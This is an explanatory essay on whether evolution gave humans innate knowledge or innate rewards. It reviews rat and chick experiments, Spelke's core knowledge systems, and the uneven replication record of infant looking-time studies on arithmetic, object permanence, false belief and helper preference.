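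Animals fail at similar inferences when they have to act to get something. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. When the lever no longer produced food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after they received the food again and found they didn't want it. Robinson and Berridge cite similar failures with salt. A new need may therefore change the appeal of a cue in front of the animal without changing the value of a plan. A theory built on trained predictors would have to explain this difference.

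The salt result also makes the two accounts harder to tell apart. The rats behaved as if they knew, without having learned it, that salt relieves salt deficiency. That would count as innate knowledge under a broad enough definition. But this information could consist only of a rule for producing rewards, which is the form it would take under the reward account.

### What rats can do without a cortex

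Byrnes's division also implies that the Steering Subsystem can handle whatever an animal must do from birth. In 1982 Sue Carter and colleagues reported that infant rats whose cortex had been surgically removed appeared to suckle normally and grew into healthy adults. Byrnes infers that the pups could also find the nipple, and suggests they could do so by moving towards a stronger smell and turning at random when they met an obstacle.

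This shows that a behaviour can look purposeful without needing the cortex, so a newborn's abilities may not reflect innate cortical knowledge. But the operation left other parts of the Learning Subsystem in place, such as the striatum, so it doesn't show that the hypothalamus and brainstem are sufficient. Suckling also doesn't involve anything as abstract as the object and number systems that Spelke proposes.

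### Rewards as a way of choosing experiences

So far, inherited rewards have explained what an animal wants, but the knowledge account is mainly about what infants know. A predictor can attach fear to the concept of a spider only after the cortex has formed that concept. Byrnes thinks the cortex forms concepts by learning to predict its inputs, but that doesn't explain why it would learn the useful patterns first.

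In *Self-tuition as an Essential Design Feature of the Brain* (2022), David Leopold and Bruno Averbeck propose that the hypothalamus motivates young animals to explore, and that exploration produces the experiences that train the telencephalon, the division of the forebrain that includes the cortex and striatum. They think this matters most in humans and other primates, which have large brains, complicated social lives and long childhoods.

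Leopold and Averbeck's division of labour closely resembles Byrnes's, but they are more interested in how innate motives lead the cortex to acquire useful concepts, while Byrnes asks how an innate reaction becomes linked to the right concept once the cortex has learned it. The reward account needs both explanations. Self-tuition is a proposal about how to interpret existing anatomy and behaviour, and it doesn't establish how much an infant could learn about objects or people this way in its first few months.

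### Can the genome reach a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution probably can't build circuitry to detect that someone is thinking about death, cheating on a partner or another person's status. He compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees but can't say before training which parts of the network will represent a tree. Turner accepts that the genome can connect a detector for cute faces to the retina, because the cells there are in predictable places. But his estimates of the chance that evolution found a way to locate many abstract concepts have ranged from only 3% to 8%.

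He also considers whether the concept of a person might reliably develop in the same place in the cortex relative to simpler visual features. This is unlikely, because people born blind still care about others even though the functions of their cortex are arranged very differently. Byrnes's scheme is consistent with this, since voices and touch can also switch on his conspecific signal.

Several readers replied that the genome only needs a rough proxy, as in imprinting, where size and movement are normally enough to identify a chick's mother. Turner answered that imprinting relies on something the chick can sense directly, so it doesn't show that the genome can locate an abstract concept. Others pointed out that animals had elaborate systems for regulating the body long before they had a cortex, and that evolution could have connected the newer parts of the brain to these systems through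 bodily sensations. Turner expects some of this to happen but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract ideas.

Turner and Byrnes disagree less than it may seem. A trained predictor doesn't require the genome to specify where in the brain a concept will be, and Turner expects evolution to work through such indirect mechanisms. But his argument exposes a limit, because the predictor needs a signal from the senses or the body that occurs often enough when the concept applies. It's easy to think of such a signal for spiders, and eye contact may be one for admiration. Turner couldn't think of any that would reliably indicate being cheated, although people in many societies punish cheats.

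This difficulty arises only if the brain learns its concepts from scratch. If Spelke is right that infants start with a system for representing social beings, evolution could attach rewards directly to that system's output. A little innate knowledge would then make innate rewards much easier to specify.

### Rewards that people acquire

Rigoli questions whether as much of the reward function is inherited as the reward account suggests. He accepts that food, water and pain have innate value, and thinks the evidence supports innate social and curiosity motives too. But he argues that people and animals can also come to value new things for their own sake.

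Rigoli's main evidence is a 2005 experiment by John Parkinson and colleagues. They repeatedly showed rats a cue followed by sugar water, then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever whose only effect was to turn on the cue. He reasons that they should have stopped if they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar water, and concludes that the cue had become a reward in itself.

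The prediction-error equation can also explain this result. The cue gained a high value during training and kept it because the rats never experienced the cue together with sickness. When a press turns on the cue, r is zero but γV(s′) is large, so δ is positive and strengthens the habit of pressing. The rats would behave as Parkinson and colleagues observed even if their innate reward function had never changed. Repeatedly showing the cue without sugar could separate the explanations, because a stored value should eventually fade, while a cue that had become rewarding in itself should stay rewarding for longer.

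Rigoli's other proposal is potentially a bigger challenge to the reward account. In what he calls imitative incentive learning, a person adopts the goals that another person pursues. If this is common, evolution may have settled fairly little about what a particular adult wants. A child could learn to prize cattle in one society and exam results in another. Byrnes's drive for admiration would be one reason to copy other people's goals, and Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured imitation because it makes social learning and cooperation easier. The reward account can therefore include imitation, but only if evolution supplied some rules for acquiring rewards as well as the rewards themselves. The more those rules depend on culture, the less the inherited part explains by itself.

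### What would test the scheme?

Marblestone says it is hard to name the exact next experiment for a theory as speculative as Byrnes's. Neuroscientists have good evidence for several of its parts, such as prediction errors in dopamine neurons and hypothalamic cells that produce hunger. They have not shown that the parts work together as Byrnes describes, especially for social drives.

Byrnes suggests starting with an innate face detector, tracing where its output goes and testing each target as a candidate for the conspecific signal. The salt experiment might allow a more decisive test. If researchers switched off the proposed salt predictor in salt-deprived rats, the animals should no longer be drawn to the lever but should still drink salt solution eagerly once they tasted it. Robinson and Berridge stained the brains of 21 other rats for a protein that marks recent neural activity. They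 found the largest increases in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, when the salt cue and the salt deficiency occurred together. Researchers could look for the predictor there, but activity in a region can't show that the region contains a predictor or that an innate signal trained it.

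## What do infants seem to know, and how is it tested?

If evolution supplied knowledge of the world, babies should have some of it before they have had much chance to learn. But they can't describe what they expect, and at first they can't do much to act on it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget tested babies by hiding toys from them. Until they are about nine months old, babies who watch someone cover a toy with a cloth don't lift the cloth, although they are able to grasp one. Piaget concluded that an object stops existing for a young baby when it disappears from view.

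But fetching the toy takes two coordinated actions, and Piaget himself had observed that babies only begin to combine actions this way at about nine months. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) argued that younger babies might know where the toy is but be unable to organise the search, so they used a test that only requires the baby to look.

### What researchers time, and what they infer

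In a habituation experiment, a baby sits in front of a small stage and sees the same event over and over. Observers watch the baby's eyes through peepholes and hold down a button for as long as the baby looks. They either can't see the stage or don't know which event is on it. A trial ends when the baby has looked away for two seconds. Once the baby's looking time over three trials has fallen to half of what it was on the first three, the experimenter shows something different. Babies usually look longer at displays that seem new to them, so whether they start looking longer again gives a clue to how they perceived the original.

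A violation-of-expectation test compares how long babies look at a possible event and an impossible one. If they look longer at the impossible event, and control experiments rule out simpler explanations, researchers infer that the babies had an expectation and noticed that the event violated it. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) set out this reasoning in *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*. "Surprise" here means only extra attention. Many experiments first habituate babies to one event, then show them the possible and impossible versions.

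### Six systems

Spelke's six core systems cover different parts of a baby's world, and each leaves out a good deal:

| System | What it represents | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Places | The distances and directions of the surfaces around the ground | Disoriented toddlers ignore a brightly coloured wall when they look for a hidden toy |
| Objects | Solid bodies that hold together and persist | Babies don't use shape or colour to keep track of hidden objects |
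| Number | Roughly how many things or events there are | Newborns can match 4 or 12 objects to the same number of sounds, but fail when the choice is between 4 and 8 |
| Forms | The shapes and uses of natural things, especially plants | Researchers have studied this system least |
| Agents | Beings that move themselves and act efficiently to reach goals | Newborns are as interested in the movements of a hen as in those of a person |
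| Social beings | Beings who share attention and emotion | Young babies seem to treat a movement as social or as aimed at an object, but not as both |

Spelke expects a core system to emerge early, apply to one domain, represent abstract properties and exist in other animals. It should also work automatically and unconsciously, in much the same way throughout life. She thinks these features belong together. For example, a system abstract enough to suit many species should also remain useful as a child grows up. The evidence is strongest for places, objects and number, and she presents the other three systems as hypotheses.

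In a commentary on Spelke's précis, Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu question whether the systems are so resistant to experience. They describe experiments in which adults and preschoolers saw a few violations of core principles, such as a ball going through a wall, and then became more likely to predict further violations. Participants changed their minds more readily about agents than about objects, so Liu and Xu suggest that the object system belongs to perception and the agent system to belief. However, these experiments measured explicit predictions. An automatic system could keep producing the expectation that walls stop balls even after a person had concluded that this wall was an exception. Liu and Xu propose testing people under mental load to find out whether this happens.

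### What babies expect of objects

The object system, on Spelke's account, follows four principles:

- Cohesion: an object holds together and keeps its boundaries as it moves.
- Continuity: an object follows a connected path and doesn't vanish from one place and reappear in another.
- Solidity: two objects can't occupy the same space at the same time.
- Contact: an inanimate object starts to move only when another object touches it.

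In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) tested whether babies see a partly hidden object as a single thing. Their first experiment involved 32 babies, averaging just under four months old. Half watched a rod slide from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once these babies had habituated, looking less as the display became familiar, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and two short rods with a gap between them. At the first showing of each, the babies looked at the complete rod only 0.6 seconds longer than they had looked on their last habituation trial, but at the broken rod 32.2 seconds longer. Apparently they had seen the original rod as whole.

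The other 16 babies had seen only the top of the rod move while the bottom stayed still. They looked 8.2 seconds longer at the complete rod and 7.9 seconds longer at the broken one, so broken rods aren't simply more interesting. The effect in the first group came mostly from the first pair of test trials, with no reliable difference on the second pair.

The babies perceived a connected rod only when it moved. When another 16 babies saw a stationary rod behind the block, their looking rose by 3.5 seconds for the complete rod and 4.6 seconds for the broken one, which is no real preference. Adults see such a rod as continuous because its ends line up and have the same colour, but these cues didn't help the babies. In later experiments, the babies' chairs moved along with the rod so that its image stayed in the same part of their visual field, and they still perceived one connected rod. Their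 perception depended on the rod moving through the scene, which suggests that babies treat surfaces that move together as parts of one body.

Baillargeon and colleagues tested persistence and solidity together. They habituated 21 babies, aged five months and 12 days on average, to a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Then they placed a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped on reaching it, after 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen continued through the space where the box should have been, then swung back to reveal the box intact. They created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second stage, identical except that it had no box. By switching the lights mid-swing, they changed which stage the baby saw.

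The impossible event repeated the full swing that the babies had grown tired of, while the possible event showed a new, shorter one. A baby who had forgotten the box should therefore have preferred the possible event. Instead, the babies looked longer at the impossible one on all three pairs of trials. If they had no real preference, a difference this large would occur about four times in 10,000. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the analysis partly counted each baby's repeated preference as new evidence, using 83 degrees of freedom for only 21 babies.

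In a control experiment with 22 other babies, the box stood to one side of the screen's path, and the babies showed no overall preference. Those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so the movement itself drew some attention, but not enough to explain the main result. Baillargeon (1987) used a similar method in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* and found that the older group looked longer at the impossible event, as did the younger babies who habituated quickly.

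In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke, Karen Breinlinger and their colleagues tested solidity with a falling ball. Four-month-olds watched a ball drop behind a screen, which then lifted to show the ball on the floor. Once the babies had habituated, the experimenters added a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again. The babies looked longer when the ball turned up on the floor than when it lay on the shelf. Once again, the ball's position was more familiar in the impossible outcome.

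Babies of this age don't expect everything that adults do. The 1992 experiments found no sign that four-month-olds expect an unsupported ball to keep falling. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that six-month-olds expect a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path, but not to keep moving smoothly in the same direction. Spelke interprets this as a stable core of knowledge to which children later add other principles. But learning could also explain this pattern. A baby never sees one solid object pass through another, but often sees things stop, turn or rest on supports, so solidity and continuity may be easier to learn than gravity and inertia.

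In the best-known experiment, from Karen Wynn's *Addition and subtraction by human infants* (1992), five-month-olds saw one doll on a stage. A screen then hid it, and the babies watched a hand place a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if it revealed one doll than if it revealed two. Other babies, who had seen two dolls and then watched a hand remove one, looked longer if two remained than if one did. In a further experiment, babies who had seen one doll added to another looked longer at three dolls than at two, so they weren't just expecting more dolls than before.

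A baby could notice that one of two dolls is missing without doing arithmetic or having any concept of number. Spelke thinks that people track up to about three individual objects with the object system and estimate larger groups with the number system. On this view, a baby who sees one doll instead of two notices that a particular object has vanished, which violates continuity. Tests with larger groups give better evidence of approximate arithmetic. After babies saw ten objects go behind a screen and five come out, they looked longer if the screen lifted to reveal ten instead of five.

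The contact principle applies only to inanimate things. As Saxe (2005) reports in *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects*, infants accept that a person can start moving without a push, but still expect people to be solid. Infants therefore seem to apply the principles selectively.

The system's limits suggest how it works. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that appeared in turn from opposite sides of one screen. When the researchers removed the screen, the babies were no more surprised by one object than by two, although they had noticed that the duck and shoe looked different. If the objects appear from behind two screens with an empty gap between them, babies expect two, because a single object would have had to cross the gap unseen.

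Spelke says that studies of reaching confirm all the looking-time findings about objects that she cites. This matters because looking is an indirect measure and the infant experiments have a mixed replication record. But Baillargeon and colleagues (1985) pointed out that a baby who reaches for an object after the lights go out may just be continuing a movement it had already begun. Rachel Clifton and colleagues (1991) partly avoided this problem by using sounds to tell babies in the dark which of two familiar objects was present. The babies adjusted their reach to the object's size.

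### Early doesn't mean innate

In *Perception of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and Johnson call innate core knowledge a dominant account of what infants know about objects, but none of the four classic experiments can exclude learning. By three months, a baby who is awake for eight hours a day has spent about 700 hours looking at the world, and people and furniture have repeatedly blocked its view of other things.

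Newborns give a more direct test, and they initially failed the rod task. In 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues habituated newborns to the moving, partly hidden rod and found that they then looked longer at the complete rod, the opposite of what four-month-olds do. This suggests that the newborns had seen two separate pieces. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin later found that two-month-olds could perceive a connected rod if a smaller block hid less of it.

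Babies might learn during those months to see the rod as one object, or they might only get better at detecting smooth motion, which newborns do poorly. If newborns can't tell that the two ends are moving together, they can't use a built-in principle of cohesion to connect them. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues tested this in 2006 with stroboscopic motion, in which the rod jumps from one position to the next instead of gliding, and this time newborns perceived a connected rod. Spelke regards success with this kind of motion as a sign that the superior colliculus processes it. If she is right, the ability is present at birth and becomes more visible as motion perception matures, which would require both innate knowledge and a developmental schedule.

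Her definition of "innate" allows for this, but it also risks making claims of innate knowledge untestable. When newborns fail a test, a defender can say that they hadn't yet received usable information, and when older babies succeed, that the knowledge was there all along. To test such claims, researchers must separately measure what newborns can perceive. The stroboscopic experiment is valuable because researchers changed the input and found the ability that had seemed to be missing.

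### Chicks that have never seen an object disappear

Chicks can walk within hours of hatching, so they suit controlled rearing. They also imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life and approach it as they would a mother hen, so researchers can measure approach instead of looking time.

In 1995 Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a triangle partly covered by a bar. Given a choice later, the chicks approached a complete triangle rather than one with a piece missing where the bar had been. Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) tested something closer to solidity. They trained chicks to rejoin their companion object after watching it disappear behind one of two identical screens. Then they replaced the screens with two that differed in height, width or slant, so that only one could be hiding the object, and the chicks went to that one. Even chicks that had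 never been able to touch or peck the object succeeded, although they had seen it disappear during training.

Aditya Prasad, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood (2019) removed that experience as well. They raised chicks in chambers where screens displayed virtual objects. The chicks came to track hidden objects within days, even if they had never seen one object pass behind another. Chicks raised with objects that moved in an abrupt, discontinuous way did not develop this ability. So the chicks didn't have to learn from seeing objects disappear, but they did need some normal visual experience. That might mean an innate system deteriorates or fails to mature without suitable input. The result would also fit a generic learner with a loss function that penalises abrupt changes, like the one Marblestone and colleagues describe, because such a learner needs smooth motion to train on.

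This is much better evidence of unlearned competence than anything from four-month-old babies. Spelke also uses it to argue against the suggestion that babies learn about objects from light that reaches the womb, since most controlled-rearing experiments also keep the animals in darkness before birth or hatching. But the evidence comes from birds that must find their way around almost immediately. Human babies can't crawl for months, so evolution may have left them to learn what a chick needs to know on its first day.

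Developmental psychologists David Moore and David Lewkowicz object more generally to inferences from animals to babies. In *How do babies come to know what babies know?* (2024), they compare a bird's wing with a human arm, which share an ancestral structure but have very different bones. They also argue that raising an animal without some experience shows at most that the experience isn't directly involved in an ability's development, not that the ability is innate. The comparison with wings is fair, but similar successes and failures in chicks and babies make a shared system more plausible than a single similarity would. Newborns' success with stroboscopic motion is especially useful evidence because it comes from humans.

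### The dispute over Spelke's book

Moore and Lewkowicz mainly object that Spelke doesn't explain how core knowledge develops. Every ability emerges through interactions between genes and their surroundings, including the chemical environment of the cell and the activity of other neurons. They think that calling an ability "core" discourages scientists from investigating that process. They also don't see why abilities present at birth should be more fundamental than those that appear later, since walking takes about a year to develop and is no less important.

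Spelke replies that they define learning too broadly. If every functional change caused by experience counts as learning, so does a concussion. They also want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. She considers this standard impossible to meet, because no experiment can remove the stimulation an animal gets from its own heartbeat. She prefers to test specific claims about what an infant could have learned and from which experiences.

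Spelke makes the stronger argument about standards, but Moore and Lewkowicz are right that the mechanism is largely missing. Her idea that spontaneous brain activity before birth prepares infants for objects is still a guess, based on an analogy with fetal mice. Without a mechanism, it is hard to tell whether evolution supplied the object principles themselves or a process that reliably produces them.

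In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence (2024) accept innate abstract representations in all six areas but find a list of six systems "too confining". They propose asking what belongs to the "acquisition base", meaning all the unlearned psychological structures from which people acquire their concepts. This base might include a universal grammar, rules for reasoning about causes, biases in attention and a separate system for the exact numbers one, two and three. It need not all be present at birth.

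Spelke worries that too many innate concepts would make learning harder by giving a child too many combinations to consider. Margolis and Laurence answer that even a learner with only sensory representations could combine them endlessly without finding the right hypothesis. They add that adults have far more concepts than babies and still learn. They conclude that children probably need additional innate structure to narrow the search.

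They doubt, for example, that a child could ever acquire the idea of possibility without an innate way to represent what might happen. Spelke agrees that this capacity may be innate, but thinks it could build on the core place system. When a rat finds a familiar route blocked, it pauses, and its place cells fire in sequences that match the alternative routes. A distinctive pattern of activity in the hippocampus accompanies these sequences and may keep the rat from confusing imagined journeys with real ones. This is a plausible starting point for thinking about possible actions, but a general concept of what could have been true would require much more.

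Margolis and Laurence also include "particular types of motivations" in the acquisition base. An inherited interest in faces could therefore be part of a nativist theory of concepts under their definition, although the reward account also says that evolution supplied such interests.

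## How well have the infant findings held up?

The best-known experiments on infant knowledge tested groups of about 20 babies or fewer, and results from groups this small can easily be wrong. Over the past decade, psychologists have begun to pool the old results and repeat some of the experiments with hundreds of babies.

### Why looking times are easy to misread

A baby may look away from a puppet stage because it is hungry, or keep staring because it is tired. These differences average out over a large enough group, but recruiting babies is slow. *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) collected the experiments modelled on Wynn's study of adding and removing dolls. Half of the 26 samples had 16 babies or fewer. On average, babies looked longer at the wrong number of dolls, by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely looking times vary (d = 0.34).

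Suppose 0.34 is the true effect, and a laboratory tests 16 babies who each see both outcomes. If a baby's two looking times correlate at 0.5, as Christodoulou and colleagues assume, the statistic that the laboratory calculates should come out at around

t = d√n = 0.34 × √16 = 1.36

With 16 babies, a result is statistically significant if t reaches 2.13, which will happen only about 25% of the time. The laboratory would need about 70 babies to raise that chance to 80%, the usual target, but the largest of the 26 samples had 46.

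Small samples also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 16 babies, a result is significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.53 (2.13 ÷ 4), which is more than 50% larger than the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large. But a single failed replication with 16 babies is weak evidence against an effect, because three out of four such replications would fail even if the effect were real.

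Researchers also have to decide which babies to leave out. In a typical arithmetic sample, they excluded about one baby for fussiness for every three they kept. This is reasonable, since a crying baby isn't watching the dolls. But researchers who make these decisions after seeing the looking times, or who try several definitions of "fussy", can accidentally produce a statistically significant result from noise. Preregistration, which means publishing the rules before collecting data, removes much of this freedom, but it wasn't yet standard when the classic experiments took place.

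Even a reliable difference can be hard to interpret, because babies sometimes prefer what they have already seen. They tend to do this when they are younger or have had too little time to take in a display, and to prefer a new display once the old one is familiar. For example, David Moore and Scott Johnson found that three-month-olds preferred the familiar display in a spatial task, while five-month-olds preferred the new one. Mistaking one preference for the other can reverse the conclusion. If Slater's newborns preferred what was familiar, they had seen the partly hidden rod as one whole rod, not as two pieces. They more likely preferred what was new, since Slater's team had habituated them first.

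### Can babies add?

Wynn's original results only just reached significance. The Replicability-Index blog post *Baby Einstein* (2019) gives the p-values of her first two experiments as .046 and .047. The second comes from a one-tailed test, which halves the p-value by counting only differences in the predicted direction. Real effects usually produce some much smaller p-values, so two results this close to the .05 limit are a reason for caution.

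Later studies give the finding more support. Christodoulou and colleagues pooled 26 samples, with 550 babies in total. Babies looked longer at the wrong number in 22 of the samples, and the difference was significant in 12 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from 0.19 to 0.48.

Five tests for selective publication gave mixed results, so it is less clear how much of this effect comes from it. One test estimates which studies are missing from the literature and adds them, which lowers the effect to 0.24. Another estimates what an extremely large study would find and puts the effect at almost exactly zero, though critics think this method lowers the effect too much when samples are small or there are few studies.

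A further test suggested little bias, because 12 results were significant and the samples' statistical power should have produced 11. But the test estimated power from the effects observed in the same samples, so exaggerated effects would also have raised the expected number. If the true effect were 0.34 in every sample, only about eight results would be expected to reach significance with samples of these sizes. Some excess could also arise without bias if the effect really differs between versions of the experiment.

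Christodoulou and colleagues conclude that publication bias is probably moderate and the effect is probably real. Their conclusion seems fair, and it carries extra weight because one of the three researchers, David Moore, is a critic of Spelke. But if the true effect size is 0.24, a laboratory would need to test about 140 babies to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The clearest failures came from Ann Wakeley, Susan Rivera and Jonas Langer, who in 2000 showed computerised versions of the task to three groups of 22 to 24 babies. None of the groups had a reliable preference. In the pooled data, puppet shows produced an effect of 0.39, while computer displays produced 0.22, which isn't reliably different from zero. The puppeteer has to know which outcome is coming and might handle the dolls differently as a result, but the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance.

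Babies might also produce Wynn's result simply because they prefer looking at what is familiar. In her original addition and subtraction tasks, the wrong number matched the number of dolls on the stage before the screen went up. In 2006, Melissa Clearfield and Shannon Westfahl repeated Wynn's addition task and got her result, but babies who first had eight familiarisation trials with the wrong outcome then looked longer at the right one. Two other teams gave babies extra familiarisation and found that they still looked longer at wrong answers. In the pooled data, familiarisation trials made no reliable difference. So familiarity influences some of the results, but doesn't seem to explain the effect as a whole.

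The effect may not mean that babies are doing arithmetic. Claudia Uller and colleagues found it in 1999 when babies saw the first doll on the stage before the screen hid it, but not when both dolls went behind a screen that was already up. The sum is the same in both versions, so the difference makes more sense if babies keep track of a particular doll they have seen in place, as Spelke's object system would allow.

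### Did the babies know the screen couldn't pass through the box?

The simplest alternative explanation for Baillargeon's screen results is that babies like to watch things move, and the screen moved more in the impossible event because it made a full swing. In 1999 Rivera, Wakeley and Langer left out the habituation trials and found that babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way.

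Richard Bogartz, Jeanne Shinskey and Thomas Schilling (2000) proposed that familiarity explained how long the babies looked. They habituated different groups of babies to different events, including the impossible one, and then showed every group the same set of events. How long the babies looked depended on how the test events compared with what they had seen before, not on whether the events were possible. In a second experiment, babies who had fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement. The full swing was the familiar movement in the original study, so a baby who hadn't seen enough of it might look longer at the impossible event without thinking about the box. Cara Cashon and Leslie Cohen made a similar argument the same year from tests of eight-month-olds.

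Baillargeon's own data are a problem for this explanation. A preference for the familiar should be strongest in babies who are slow to habituate, since they have learned least about the display. But in her 1987 study, the younger babies who looked longer at the impossible event were the ones who habituated quickly. The control experiment with the box to one side also counts against both alternatives, since the preference disappeared even though the movements and habituation were the same.

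In 2004 Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Laura Brueckner removed the habituation trials from a different task, which gave infants much less opportunity to develop a familiarity preference. Four-month-olds looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a screen too narrow to hide it.

The screen experiment is weak evidence by itself, because movement and familiarity clearly affect how long babies watch a swinging screen. Wang's experiment is better evidence that four-month-olds represent hidden objects, because the critics' main explanation doesn't apply to it. No large group of laboratories has yet repeated either experiment with a shared method.

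### Do infants know when someone is mistaken?

A child who understands false beliefs knows that people act on what they think is true, even when they are wrong. Children usually can't answer questions about this until about age four. But in their review *Early False-Belief Understanding*, Scott and Baillargeon argue that other kinds of test reveal this understanding in infants under two. If so, children acquire it very early, which makes it more plausible that they inherit part of it.

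Some of the evidence comes from anticipatory looking, in which researchers record where a child looks just before somebody acts. Kaltefleiter (2022) traces its use in testing children's understanding of false beliefs to a 1994 study by Wendy Clements and Josef Perner. In 2007 Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed two-year-olds a film in which an actor watched a puppet hide a ball in one of two boxes. The puppet took the ball away while the actor's back was turned. Most of the children then looked towards where the actor wrongly believed the ball to be.

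This result has not held up. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis and colleagues (2021) tested 160 toddlers with the original films. Their team included two of the original researchers. Only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place, even when they didn't need to consider the actor's beliefs. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the task can't be used to assess false-belief understanding in two-year-olds, which means it can't show that toddlers lack that understanding either. FORRT's replication record for the 2007 study lists three replications, all of which failed.

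Violation-of-expectation tests of false belief have also had replication problems. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce the finding that 18-month-olds expect a person with a false belief to act on it. The infants' looking times suggested that they had no clear prediction. Another task did replicate, showing that two-year-olds are sensitive to whether someone is ignorant of a fact. Ignorance is simpler to track, because the child only needs to register that the person lacks some information, not what the person believes instead.

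The largest study looked at this simpler ability. It was the second project of ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment and pool their data. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months old and 703 adults to see whether their anticipatory looks depended on whether a character knew something. The adults' looks did, but the toddlers' did not in the way the researchers had predicted.

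In pilot studies, toddlers anticipated what a character would do to reach a goal, so they could follow the basic action. They might not distinguish knowledge from ignorance at all, or the task might have required too much attention. The study is difficult to dismiss as the work of hostile critics, since the collaborators included Baillargeon. But it never tested false beliefs, so it fails to support the early-understanding view but doesn't directly refute it.

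Another approach is to test whom toddlers like. In Woo (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, toddlers saw somebody who wanted a particular toy, and two other characters who each opened a box. If the characters had seen the toys change places, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy inside. If the characters hadn't seen the change, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be. The toddlers apparently cared about what the characters meant to do, even when a false belief led a character to open the wrong box. The experiment is ingenious, but its result needs a large replication as much as the earlier ones did.

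### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes repeatedly trying and failing to climb a hill. A second shape, the helper, pushed it up from below, and a third, the hinderer, pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. The finding drew wide attention because it suggested that babies judge others' behaviour before anyone could have taught them to.

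*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports the fourth ManyBabies project, which repeated the hill experiment with preregistered methods. The researchers tested 1,018 babies between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, in 37 laboratories on five continents, and analysed data from 567 after exclusions. In the social condition, 49.34% of the babies chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

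These percentages imply that about 300 babies were in the social condition, which gives a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. The experiment could have missed a very slight preference for helpers, but not one anywhere near the 2007 result. An earlier meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian (2018) found that about two-thirds of infants and toddlers preferred helpful characters across various tasks. The preference in the hill experiment now looks much weaker than that. However, 44% of the babies were excluded, which leaves some doubt about how well the shared procedure held their attention.

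Lucca and colleagues later corrected one exploratory result. They had reported that babies who habituated to the hill scene were more likely to choose the character that pushed upwards, but because of how they had coded the two conditions, their estimate was for the control condition alone. When they analysed the conditions together, they found no reliable effect of habituation. The correction doesn't change the study's conclusions. It does remove some possible support for the 2007 finding, because a defender could have used the original result to argue that the preference appears only in babies who have taken in the scene, and so explain the null result.

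The experiment measured which character babies reached for, so it gives no reason to distrust violation of expectation as a method. The null result bears on whether babies have an innate tendency to evaluate others, but it doesn't favour either the knowledge account or the reward account. A built-in liking for helpers would fit the reward account at least as well as the knowledge account, since liking is a matter of value.

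The failed replication of the hill scene fits Spelke's theory rather well. She thinks that babies younger than about ten months can't combine the agent system with the social system, so they can't understand social goals such as helping. Hamlin (2023) disagrees in *Core morality?*, which reviews evidence that young infants do understand social goals and intentions. Her case also draws on other experiments, which the failure of one scene doesn't refute. But the hill scene started this line of research, so the related findings need the same kind of test before they can count as strong evidence.

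### How good is the method?

In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (2023), Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon defend the use of looking times, arguing that researchers can now compare them with brain activity and other behaviour. In one of the arithmetic studies, Andrea Berger and colleagues (2006) recorded electrical activity in babies' brains as they saw right and wrong answers. The wrong answers produced a pattern like the one adults show when they detect an error. But the team analysed only babies who had looked longer at the wrong answer, so they couldn't tell whether the other babies' brains responded differently.

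Studies of what babies do after a surprise are more convincing. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. The babies then tended to bang the toy that had passed through the wall and drop the one that had floated. A general attraction to unusual displays would not explain why they tested the two toys in different ways. In 2021 Jasmin Perez and Feigenson reported that babies who looked longest at impossible events at 11 months tended to do so again at 17 months, which would not happen if the differences between babies were pure noise.

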